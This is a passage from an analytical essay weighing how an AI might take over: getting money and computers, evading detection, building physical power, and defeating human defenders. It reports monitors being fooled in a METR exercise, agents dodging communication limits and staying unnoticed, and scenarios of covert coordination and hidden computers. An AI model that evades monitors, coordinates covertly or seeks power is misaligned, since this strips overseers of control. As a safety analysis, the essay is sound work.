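Several parts of step 1 have therefore already happened. AI agents can do work that clients would pay for, and they have broken into computers run by companies and a government. People routinely hire strangers over the internet. Other parts have only been partly shown. Models can change people's opinions but don't reliably change their behavior, and nobody has shown an AI running a business that pays for its own computers without a person behind it. No AI is known to have built up money, computers and helpers and then kept them when people tried to take them away. The usual objections to step 1 are mostly about that last part.

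An AI would first have to get past identity checks. Banks ask for documents, and so do many of the platforms where people find work. All 358 freelancers recruited for the index had verified accounts, and they had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs, so a newcomer would be competing with established workers. A common reply is that the AI could work with a person or company that already has the documents and reputation it needs. That is plausible, since people have lent their names to bad causes before. But the partner would legally own the money, and could keep it, confess, or get arrested.

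By most estimates, Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, built up about a million bitcoins, worth tens of billions of dollars at recent prices. Nobody has established who Nakamoto is, so the case is good evidence that an unidentified party can acquire and hold great wealth online. But almost none of those coins have ever moved, so it doesn't show that such a party could spend much of that wealth and stay unidentified.

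Detection is a more serious problem for current models, which METR found to be poor at stealth. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI might, trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once with access to the researcher's notes, and they can usually read a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that evading the monitors would be very hard for current models. That protection depends on models continuing to reason in writing and on somebody reading that reasoning.

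The record of 2026 is not very encouraging about the second condition. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its security tests and found three of its four break-ins. The fourth happened in January, but the company came across it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious. The Australian government learned in September about a breach in June. The agents' activity went unnoticed or unreported even though none of them is known to have been trying to stay hidden for months.

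On the other hand, these searches eventually worked because the company had a record of everything its models did. An AI running on a stranger's computer would leave its developer no such record. The people most likely to notice it would be the machine's owner, a bank or the police. They would see its effects but not its reasoning, and might find those effects hard to tell apart from the work of human criminals.

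An AI that behaved well would have less reason to hide. If it did useful work at a good price, its customers might be glad to have it, and some would object if the authorities turned it off. The detection argument depends on people wanting to stop the AI once they discover it, which is a fair assumption if the AI is stealing from them but doubtful if it is a popular supplier.

METR judged that, inside a company, a determined effort would have stopped any rogue deployment that the AI agents of early 2026 could have set up. On the open internet, however, the machines belong to many owners in many countries, and no one person can turn them all off. Ordinary malware has exploited this for decades. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from late 2008 onwards, and despite an international campaign against it, it was still on hundreds of thousands about ten years later.

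Conficker was a small program, though, and it could survive on an old office computer that nobody looked after. The most capable AI models need specialised chips that use a lot of electricity, and a fairly small number of companies own most of them. If a superintelligence needed a data centre to run, it would have far fewer places to hide than a worm, and the data centre's owner would see how much electricity it used. But shutting it down might be as hopeless as getting rid of Conficker was if it could rewrite itself to run well on ordinary machines. Nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would need, but that would affect people's chances of shutting it down more than the speed of its internet connection would.

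## From computers to physical power

Suppose the AI has completed step 1. It has money, computers and people working for it, and nobody has been able to take them away. It still can't do physical work itself, so to complete step 2 it has to gain physical power that doesn't depend on people. This is the part sceptics most often say they can't imagine.

An AI trying to turn control of computers into physical power would face two difficulties. If it wanted new kinds of machine, it would have to work out how to build them, which inventors normally do by trial and error. It would also have to keep its own computers running, and at present people supply the electricity, make the chips and do the repairs. Solving one of these problems wouldn't necessarily solve the other, because an AI with a good design would still need a factory to build it, and robots that could run today's factories might never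 invent anything.

### The argument from molecular machines

Yudkowsky's illustration in *AGI Ruin* relies on molecular machines, tiny devices with every atom in a chosen place, which could build other things and copy themselves. He doesn't say that a superintelligence would choose this route. He treats it as a lower bound, meaning something that a superintelligence could at least match. The argument goes roughly like this:

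1. Known physics allows machines of this kind.
2. Such machines would be enough to make an AI independent of people and more powerful than they are.
3. A superintelligence could build them, or find something that works better.
4. Therefore, a superintelligence could gain that power, whichever route it took.

If a superintelligence didn't use molecular machines, it would presumably have found something that suited it better. The conclusion would still hold, so the argument doesn't require anyone to predict the superintelligence's plans.

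Premise 3 is the problem, because physics allows many things that people can't build with the tools and materials they have. Physics allowed jet aircraft in 1600, but nobody then could make the alloys, the fuel or the tools for making the tools. A superintelligence in 1600 might have built jets far sooner than people did. How much sooner would depend on how fast it could set up mines, furnaces and workshops, which can't be worked out from the laws of aerodynamics.

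Finding out that the illustration doesn't work ought to lower anyone's confidence in the general claim at least a little, because Yudkowsky has used versions of it for many years and people tend to lead with their best example. It needn't lower his by much, since his confidence comes mainly from a broader view of what intelligence can do.

### Drexler against Smalley

The analysis Yudkowsky has in mind goes back to the engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "molecular assemblers", devices that would build things by bringing molecules together in exactly the right positions. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought assemblers were physically impossible. They debated this in four letters, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

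Smalley had objected that an assembler would need fingers to control each atom, that the fingers would be too fat to fit, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed any fingers. Enzymes, which carry out reactions in cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, already position molecules precisely without fingers.

Smalley then presented Drexler with a dilemma. If assemblers work like enzymes, they need water, and they can't make steel, silicon or most of the other materials of modern technology. If they work without water, they need a kind of chemistry that has "eluded us for centuries". Drexler chose the second option and described a miniature factory, with conveyors and positioning arms under computer control. He argued that holding molecules in place would prevent most unwanted reactions, because the wrong molecules would never meet. Smalley agreed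 that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but he thought it would usually be the wrong one, and that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would ever work reliably this way.

Smalley didn't prove that assemblers are impossible. Living cells are molecular machines that copy themselves, so the laws of nature must allow some such machines. People still disagree about whether anyone could build machines that do much more than cells do. Drexler supported his case with calculations but had no working device.

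Three years later, a committee of the US National Research Council took a middle position in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). It found that Drexler's arguments drew on accepted science. But nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas, and the range of reactions, error rates and speed that such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee pointed out that calculating that a structure would be stable doesn't tell anyone how to make it. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, published 54 years before a rocket reached orbit, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

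A decade later, Open Philanthropy still found "little consensus" among experts about whether atomically precise manufacturing was feasible or when it might arrive (*Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, 2015).

### What the laboratories have managed

In the early 2000s two of Drexler's followers, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, started a project to build a molecular factory, mainly out of diamond-like materials. They hoped to have commercial versions by 2030. In 2023 a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym reviewed the project's record and found that all its publications were theoretical. Its one experimental team had dropped diamond after ten months. A diamond surface was so hard to image that the experimenters couldn't have told whether they had put an atom in the right place. He concluded that the field was close to dead, and guessed that molecular factories were at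 least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

He also doubted that AI would shorten this much. The equations that govern atoms are too hard to solve exactly, so chemists use approximations, and a good simulation can still take a supercomputer weeks. Then somebody has to order the parts, prepare the samples, maintain the equipment, and find out why the last attempt failed. A program learning the board game Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, but no laboratory can run experiments at anything like that rate.

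These are serious reasons to doubt a short timetable, but the physicist limited them to roughly the next ten years and assumed that AI wouldn't start improving itself rapidly. Yudkowsky's claim supposes that a superintelligence already exists. Even so, a superintelligence would have to work with the same atoms and wait for the same slow deliveries.

One part of his verdict is already out of date. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), who include Freitas and Merkle, report placing 18 carbon atoms on a silicon surface, two at a time, in the shape of an X. They also attached new pairs to pairs already there. Success rates for the steps ranged from 84% to 97%. In a companion experiment, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the same company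 added carbon atoms to a bare silicon surface and removed silicon atoms from it.

So Smalley's list now has some entries, though it's still short. The apparatus runs at four degrees above absolute zero, and a single bacterium contains roughly a hundred billion atoms. Errors would also pile up. If each transfer worked 97% of the time, a run of 100 transfers would come out perfect about once in 20 tries. At 93%, it would be about once in 1,400. The National Research Council's committee had warned about this problem and noted that cells and factories get round it by catching and correcting their mistakes, but nobody has shown a molecular factory doing that.

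The experiment also gives some indication of how far theory can get by itself. When the tool pulls away from the surface, the carbon's bond to the tool has to break while its bond to the surface holds. A simple calculation put the strengths of the two bonds within about 1% of each other and, if anything, suggested that the bond to the surface would break. In the laboratory the bond to the tool nearly always broke, and the team's more elaborate simulation agreed with that result. But one unwanted structure kept turning up in the hardest step. Cowie and colleagues have two explanations for it and say they need to do more work to find out which is correct.

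### What AlphaFold settled

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses protein folding to answer people who think that theory can't get very far. He writes that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold unless it already had planet-sized computers, and that this objection became less common after AlphaFold 2.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists had been trying for about 50 years to predict the shape from the chain. Checking every possible shape would take longer than the age of the universe. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, predicted many of the shapes in an international contest about as accurately as experimenters could measure them.

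Yudkowsky is right that this embarrassed the critics. They had shown that solving the problem by brute calculation was hopeless, and concluded that it couldn't be solved at all. Anyone who now says that a superintelligence could never design a molecular machine, because the exact quantum calculations would take too long, may be making the same mistake.

AlphaFold doesn't show that thinking can replace experiments, though, because it learned from around 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. Nobody has built any of Drexler's machines, so no similar data exists for them. Everybody also knew that the folding problem had an answer, since real proteins fold by themselves, but nobody knows whether Drexler's machines can work. And predicting a shape is much easier than designing a system of parts that work together and getting somebody to make it.

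AlphaFold is much better evidence for the more modest claim that old data may contain far more than people have got out of it. A superintelligence could start with every measurement scientists have ever published. Existing data turned out to contain much of what was needed to predict protein structures, but it is hard to say how much of what a superintelligence needed would already be there.

### How many experiments would it need?

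Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online material for their book. They argue that an AI could need fewer experiments than people do by packing many tests into each one. No human scientist would want to deal with the messy results, but the approach would be worthwhile for a mind that can think very fast and has to wait a long time for each result. The AI might also find ways to make the experiments quicker.

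Suppose an invention takes 500 experiments that each last a week. Done one after another, they take nearly ten years. If none depends on the others, an AI with 50 laboratories could finish in ten weeks. But if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the other 49 laboratories don't help, and the AI can save time only by needing fewer experiments or running each one faster. If clever design cut the 500 experiments to 50, the AI would finish in about a year.

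Although a year would be very fast for building a new industry, it is a long time to keep the work secret. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* accepts that an AI might eventually build molecular machines. But it argues that most of what the AI had to learn would be specific to those machines, so it couldn't learn it from "completely unrelated experiments" that looked innocent. If that's right, the AI would have to do the suspicious work itself or get people to do it, which would give people a chance to notice and slow it down.

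The number 500 is invented. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, complains in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that hardly anyone tries to estimate how long a very capable AI would take to develop a particular technology, or what resources it would need. Epoch would probably know if many people were working on this. Until somebody produces such estimates, one side will go on assuming that the number of experiments is small and the other that it's enormous.

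### When beginners had AI advice

Anyone who does experiments for an AI will need practical skill as well as good instructions. The best evidence on how far advice alone can take someone is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory without human help. Half could use the internet but no AI, and the rest could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

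Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Before the trial, a group of specialists and proven forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. They overestimated both rates and wrongly predicted that the group with AI would do better.

People who had the AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before they got stuck. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the data were compatible with anything from a small hindrance to a 2.6-fold increase. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Both groups said that YouTube was the most useful resource, which suggests that it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching somebody than by reading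 instructions.

The models were also often wrong, especially on the task that required the most analysis. This is probably the most outdated part of the result, because the trial ran from June to August 2025. Even its newest models are now more than a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since, as the scores on the *Remote Labor Index* show. A trial with today's models might well come out differently, and a superintelligence presumably wouldn't give bad advice. An AI with money could also hire experienced people. But the trial does undermine the idea that an AI that knows everything about laboratory work could turn any willing stranger into a competent lab worker.

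### Who would keep the power on?

Even if molecular machines are impossible, an AI might still gain physical power through ordinary robots, lorries and factories, but it would need labour to run them. Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which everyone on Earth dies at the same moment. AI Impacts, a research group, replies that the AI would soon stop running too: "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI). Today's AI systems run on electricity from the grid, and people run the power stations.

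An AI would need a supply of chips as well as power stations. The machines that print the most advanced chips have more than 100,000 parts each, which come from suppliers in many countries. Those suppliers need metals, chemicals, transport and electricity. The world's energy industries alone employ tens of millions of people. Robots could take over some of this work, but they wear out, and something would have to make their replacements.

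An AI wouldn't need to replace the whole human economy, because it has no use for farms, schools or hospitals. It might also be able to run on simpler chips. Nobody knows how small an industry could be and still make everything it needs to keep going, and there are no good examples to learn from. Even North Korea, where self-reliance is official doctrine, imports oil and machinery.

All of this is a strong argument that an AI would fail if it acted too early, but a much weaker one if the AI could wait. An AI that waited could keep paying people to work, as employers do now, until it had machines that could do their jobs. It might not have to arrange much of this itself. Companies want robots because robots save on wages, so people might build most of what the AI needed and connect it to the internet.

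How long the AI would have to wait depends mostly on how fast its machines could multiply. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. If an AI began with 10,000 robots, and they and their factories doubled in number every year, it would have ten billion robots in about 20 years. If they doubled every month, it would take less than two years. Some bacteria can double in 20 minutes, which is partly why Yudkowsky's illustration uses machines of a similar size. If molecular machines are feasible, an AI might not depend on people for very long after inventing them. If they aren't, it might depend on people for decades, and someone who believes that will find the scenario less frightening.

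During that time people could, in principle, switch the AI off, but they would have to know there was a reason to. The power workers wouldn't know the whole plan and might think they were working for an ordinary employer.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

A team at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried to settle a related question, whether AI could kill everyone, by looking for a scenario in which it would succeed. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who worked on the project with an engineer and a mathematician, described it in *Scientific American*'s *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They did not consider whether an AI would try to kill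 everyone.

They examined three threats: nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change. They concluded that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe but would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction through pathogens or climate change, though either would be immensely difficult to bring about and neither could happen by accident. Vermeer concluded overall that it would be "very hard" for an AI to kill everyone, but "not completely out of the realm of possibility".

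The team also worked out what an AI would need in order to succeed:

- It would have to have extinction as an objective.
- It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to be able to carry on without people.

They concluded that the attempt would fail without all four. But Vermeer thinks it is plausible that somebody could create an AI that had them all, perhaps without meaning to.

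Headlines about the study made it sound more reassuring than it is. The team began by expecting to find no credible scenario and ended up unable to exclude two out of three. Its list of requirements is also close to what Yudkowsky's side would say, since it includes both human helpers and independence from human industry. The two sides differ mainly over how hard these things would be for a superintelligence, and the RAND team had no way to measure that. Nor did it have any way to consider threats that nobody has thought of yet. (Sceptics can fairly reply that no study could ever pass that test.)

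A more basic objection is that killing everyone is much harder than taking over. Conquerors rarely kill all of their new subjects, and they rarely need to. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered almost at once. An AI that could make people give in would have control without reaching every remote village, and could decide what to do about the villages later. So evidence that extinction would be very hard to cause is little evidence that a takeover would be.

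The comparison gives the other side only limited support. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI with only an internet connection has no army. The occupiers also still needed Dutch workers, as an AI that spared people would still need human workers, and workers can refuse. In September 1944 around 30,000 Dutch railwaymen went on strike. The Germans brought in their own staff to run the trains they needed and cut off food shipments to the west of the country, where about 20,000 people died in the famine that winter. The strike would have been far more dangerous to the Germans if nobody else could have driven the trains.

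## Prevailing over people and other AIs

An AI with machines of its own would still have to beat anyone who tried to stop it. Whether it could do so, which is step 3, depends on its power relative to theirs. A modern tank battalion could have beaten any army in 1415 while its fuel lasted, but it would hardly affect a war between great powers today. The outcome therefore depends on how capable the AI is, what people could do in response, and how much their own AIs could help them.

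### A population that lives on the internet

Most arguments that an AI would win rely on superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes does without it. He asks what would happen if AIs were only about as capable as people, but there were an enormous number of them. His argument has roughly these premises:

1. Somebody builds an AI that can do more or less any work a person can do remotely from a computer.
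2. Running the AI costs far less than training it, so whoever builds it can run a vast number of copies.
3. The copies can earn money and do research, which pays for still more copies.
4. The copies coordinate with one another against people.
5. They keep enough of their computers safe from shutdown until they are ready to fight.
6. A population with human skills, and with numbers and resources to rival humanity's, could defeat humanity.

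The AIs could win with ordinary robots, factories and military equipment if they had enough of them. Nothing on the list requires new physics or an AI smarter than a good engineer. Karnofsky doesn't defend premise 4 in the essay. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow them, because he wants to settle whether the AIs could win before asking whether they would try.

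Premise 6 is fairly easy to accept if the others are true. The premises about numbers, coordination and concealment carry most of the weight.

Karnofsky bases his number of copies on a report by Ajeya Cotra about how much computation a human-level AI might need. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetical operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second:

*10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years*

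The computation used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. He puts that at 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, not counting any extra copies that the first ones earn the money to buy.

His training run is hypothetical and very large. Meta's biggest Llama 3.1 model, one of the few large models with published figures, took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024. The same calculation for that model gives roughly 30,000 copies for a year, if each writes 50 tokens a second without a break. That is as many workers as a big company has, but too few to be a rival civilisation. Newer models take more computation to train, though their makers rarely publish how much.

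There could still be hundreds of millions of copies without a training run as big as the one Karnofsky describes, because companies also build data centres to serve their customers. The number would then depend on how much work people wanted AIs to do. But those copies would be spread over many companies and thousands of connections, which is very different from one AI with a modest connection.

### Could the copies trust one another?

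Large human conspiracies tend to fail because somebody talks. AIs might do better if they could check one another's intentions, for example by inspecting one another's inner workings. But anything that lets AIs trust one another might also make them easier to oversee. If one AI can inspect another and see that it really means to rebel, the second AI's owner may be able to see that too. If the AIs plan by email, an overseer can read the email, or pose as an AI and ask about the plan. AIs that belong to rival companies would find it particularly hard to conspire, because each company would study its own AI's workings closely but keep them secret from the others.

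One reply is that nobody knows whether people will be able to read an AI's intentions reliably, so it would be unwise to count on it. Another is that copies of the same model may not need to prove anything to one another. A copy that knows what it would do in a situation has a good idea of what the others would do, so they might act together without exchanging a message. Overseers could also predict what the other copies would do by testing one and watching it, but only if that copy can't tell it is being tested.

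So the objection makes a secret alliance among all the world's AIs look unlikely, but it is a weaker argument against coordination among a very large number of copies of one model. The OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to get around limits on communication show that agents can already coordinate to some extent, and that people can discover it.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks concealment would fail for more mundane reasons. In his 2023 essay for Understanding AI, *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, he accepts that AI may well surpass people at cognitive work but doubts that this would give it control of the world. Replying to Karnofsky in the comments, he argued that an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers would still need permits for its factories, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Its employees would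 work out what they were making, and some would report it. Lee expects that any private group trying to build a first-rate army would be "noticed and stopped long before it becomes a global threat".

This is a very good argument against an AI that has to build an army in secret. It is weaker against Karnofsky's main scenario, in which people openly build most of what the AIs need because it makes money, and the AIs mostly behave well while companies and governments give them more to run. He expects some warning signs, but points out that civil wars and revolutions have them too and can still break out very quickly. Lee agrees that a takeover would become more plausible if robots did a large share of the world's physical work, but he thinks this would take decades and that people would have time to change course.

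### An expert in ancient Rome

People arguing about relative power often use two historical comparisons. One is an imagined modern person in ancient Rome, and the other is what happened when Europeans reached the Americas.

Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, wrote *How would you take over Rome* (2012) in response to someone who had compared an AI taking over the world to a modern human taking over the Roman Empire, implying that both were impossible. He asked readers how they would take over Rome if they arrived in AD 1 knowing everything humanity knew in 2012, but without Roman citizenship or any other legal existence.

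The readers proposed many inventions, including penicillin, printing presses, better ploughs and distilled alcohol. Others objected that a printer needs paper, customers and money to start with, and that early steam engines were dangerous and inefficient largely because the available metals were so poor. Roman metals would be no better. Educated Romans could also understand a pulley once they had seen one, so the visitor wouldn't have the only pulleys for long. One reader recalled a Roman story in which a glassmaker showed the emperor Tiberius an unbreakable vase, and Tiberius had him killed after learning that nobody else knew the secret.

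Many of the plans therefore depended on getting powerful Romans to help. A visitor could cure an aristocrat's favourite slave, or befriend Tiberius before he became emperor and rule as his adviser. Some of these plans are slightly unfair comparisons because the visitor knows what is about to happen, and an AI in our own time wouldn't.

Alexander thought the comparison was unfair to the AI in two ways. Modern people aren't much more intelligent than Romans, while a superintelligence would be much more intelligent than we are. And a modern civilisation offers a genius many more ways to cause chaos than Rome did. He suggested that taking over Rome might be an upper bound on how hard an AI's task would be. But some things are harder now than they were in Rome, which had no satellites or searchable electronic records. The Romans also couldn't consult a second time traveller about what the first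 one was doing.

In Lee's more extreme version, an expert in modern weapons goes back 100,000 years and meets a tribe of Neanderthals. The expert would starve or die in a fight long before making a gun. Lee concludes that human power comes mainly from large societies of specialists, each relying on tools that other specialists made. That seems right about the lone expert, but an AI on the internet would have access to such a society and could buy many of the tools.

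### What Cortés had

The Americas are a better test in one respect, because the conquests actually happened. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, argues that small forces can sometimes conquer large regions with only a modest advantage. He says he is not a historian. His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. The table compares two of his cases with the visitor to Rome.

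| | Visitor to Rome | Cortés in Mexico | Afonso in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Everything known in 2012 | Earlier Spanish conquests, but very little about Mexico | A century of Portuguese experience around Africa |
| Tools | None | Steel armour, horses, cannons, boats | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannons |
| Disease | Not part of the plan | Smallpox killed many people on all sides | Played no part |
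| Allies | None at first | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors by the end | Local allies, who were crucial |
| Supply | None | Cut off at first, then gained men sent to arrest him | Some reinforcements from home |

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men in 1519. In the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards, and the other roughly 99% of his army was local. Many of his allies had their own reasons to fight, including resentment of Aztec rule. He negotiated with them through two interpreters, one between Spanish and Maya and the other between Maya and the Aztecs' language, which suggests that recruiting an army doesn't take much bandwidth. But he was there in person, and his allies had seen his men fight.

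Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532, during a civil war and a plague. The Spanish took another 40 years to gain complete control.

Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains part of this and experience explains much of the rest, since the Spanish had done this sort of thing before and the people they attacked hadn't. When readers objected that he had underrated disease, he added a caveat that such conquests may need "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. Afonso is his best evidence that conquest doesn't require such conditions, since neither plague nor civil war helped the Portuguese. But Afonso wanted only ports, and he had a king's support.

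Kokotajlo also says the conquistadors didn't have "many failed attempts and a few successes", but at least one of their expeditions failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander sent to arrest Cortés, later led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida, and only four of them are known to have survived.

A commenter on Understanding AI argues that Europeans weren't more intelligent than the people they conquered, but had brought weapons and diseases with them. Without those weapons, they would have needed decades to make new ones. If that's right, the conquests are poor evidence that intelligence wins, and an AI with only an internet connection would arrive without the equivalent of steel or horses.

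They are much better evidence that a newcomer can win by exploiting other people's quarrels. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between people who have AI advisers and people who don't, after which the advisers somehow end up in charge. The AIs wouldn't need an army of their own, but the human winners would have to lose control of their advisers, much as the Tlaxcalans helped Cortés win and then ended up under Spanish rule.

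### Defenders with AIs of their own

People facing a hostile AI would probably have AIs too, unlike the Aztecs, who couldn't buy horses from Spain. Yann LeCun relies on this in his argument. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that everyone would eventually have an AI assistant to handle their dealings with the digital world. He said a hostile AI trying to persuade someone would first have to get past that person's assistant, which would treat its messages like spam. LeCun also thinks that ideas in AI spread too quickly for anyone to keep a lead for long.

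A filter like that would probably stop a lot of manipulation. It would be less useful against an honest-looking offer of work, since people who want a job will tell their assistants to let job offers through. It also works only if it acts in its owner's interest. Karnofsky replies to people who expect a balance of power that it won't help if the AIs on both sides would rather cooperate with each other than with us. LeCun's defence therefore requires most AIs to be trustworthy, though not all of them.

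How much a lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the defenders' AIs are always six months behind. If ability, on some measure, doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as they are. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. With the same six-month delay, the defenders could be fairly safe in the first case and hopelessly outmatched in the second. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for self-improving AI far surpassing people relies on unsupported assumptions about growth. Even if this is a reason to doubt that the gap will open, it doesn't show that people would win if it did.

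Lee expects billions of AIs with different goals, including some that belong to criminals and foreign governments. He asked a security expert for the most important attacks on physical facilities over the previous 15 years. One was a 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid that cut power to about 200,000 people. Workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers. Lee thought that attacks 100 times more common and ten times more damaging would still be a nuisance, not a threat to human survival. But the attackers in his examples were humans trying to disrupt something, not take over the world. Still, the repair in Ukraine shows why he wants people to keep manual control of power stations and weapons.

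#### Normal or abnormal?

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, like Lee, think the important question is about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, not intelligence. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because people are already close to the limit. They therefore think auditing, monitoring and ordinary security should be enough to keep AI under control.

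AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from later in 2025, disputes nearly all of this. It argues that there is no reason for the limit to be at the human level. The best forecasters of the 1980s looked like the best possible until researchers found better ones, and then found that teams with good tools did better still. Similarly, the fastest human can run at about 25 miles an hour, but that is not the fastest anything can move. The reply concedes that forecasting may be closer to its limit than most things.

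Neither side can prove where the limits of forecasting and persuasion are. The trials of AI persuasion measured changes in opinion, so we can't infer from them whether people would act against their own interests. A takeover also wouldn't depend only on these two skills. An AI that was no better than people at predicting elections could still be far better at engineering.

The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users set the pace of AI adoption, not the most careful ones. Hospitals may take years to approve an official AI system, but a survey found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The groups that matter most in the project's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and all of them were already using AI. This is good evidence that people quickly adopt AI as an adviser, but weaker evidence that they quickly give it authority,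 since a doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion can still ignore it.

They also disagree about whether control is enough. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring is useful while AIs are roughly as capable as people, and says it could buy time. But it compares a superintelligence to a hostile intelligence service. Good passwords keep out ordinary criminals, but an organisation targeted by foreign spies also has to worry about its staff's loyalty. If the comparison holds, defenders would also need AIs that didn't want to betray them. However, the comparison assumes a large gap in ability, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt there will be one.

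### How the odds change

If the AI is only slightly more capable than the defenders, it has to be good at many things at once. *The bullseye framework*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the sceptical view that a conqueror would have to be close to the best in many different fields, which hardly any human ever is. It also includes the reply that running a multinational company takes many of the same skills, and people will want AIs that can do that. An AI could also hire people with skills it lacks, as the boss of a company can. If the AI is far more capable than the defenders, the need for many skills no longer protects them, because even the AI's weakest skills might be better than theirs.

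Having more AIs can help either side. A single rogue AI among thousands of loyal ones of similar ability would probably lose, but if the thousands were all copies of the rogue, people might have no defenders. AIs with different goals might also fight one another, which could save people or catch them in the fighting. Potential rivals also make waiting riskier for a rogue AI. If it waited ten years for people to build robots, people might also build a stronger AI in that time.

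How much people have already handed over to AI may matter as much as either of these. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat a system's effective power as a combination of its abilities, its autonomy, its resources, the authority people have given it and its coordination with others, all of which depend on the controls around it. They offer no way to measure this power, but they explain why an off switch may be harder to use than it looks. An organisation may have the legal right to stop an AI and be able to reach the machine, yet have no other way to keep an essential service going. Switching off the system that runs a country's hospitals, for example, could kill people. Backup systems, and staff who still know how to do the work, make it much easier to switch an AI off.

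On this view, step 3 might be harder for a superintelligence that started tomorrow with one internet connection and no robots than for a much less capable AI in a world that machines already run.

### Losing control without a fight

Perhaps nobody would have to fight, and no AI would have to plan the outcome. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", in which AI replaces workers, so companies and governments need people less and have less reason to look after them. AI-made culture and AI-run bureaucracies make the change harder to reverse. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's version, from the same year, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, build up until society collapses.

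This is an alternative to the takeover scenario, since people would be giving up control by consent. But it could also lead to a takeover, because a society that had partly given up control would be much easier to take over.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these accounts are far too passive. Both accounts describe changes that reinforce one another but leave out how people push back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people who depend on AI for their living and people who have lost out to it. He also expects the outcome to differ between America, Europe and China because their institutions are very different, so he thinks a single smooth slide across the whole world is unlikely.

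He is surely right that people would resist, but it is less clear whether they would succeed. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines stayed in use. People who resisted their rulers more successfully often did so because the rulers needed them to work, or because soldiers refused to shoot. Neither would help much against a government whose workers and soldiers were machines.

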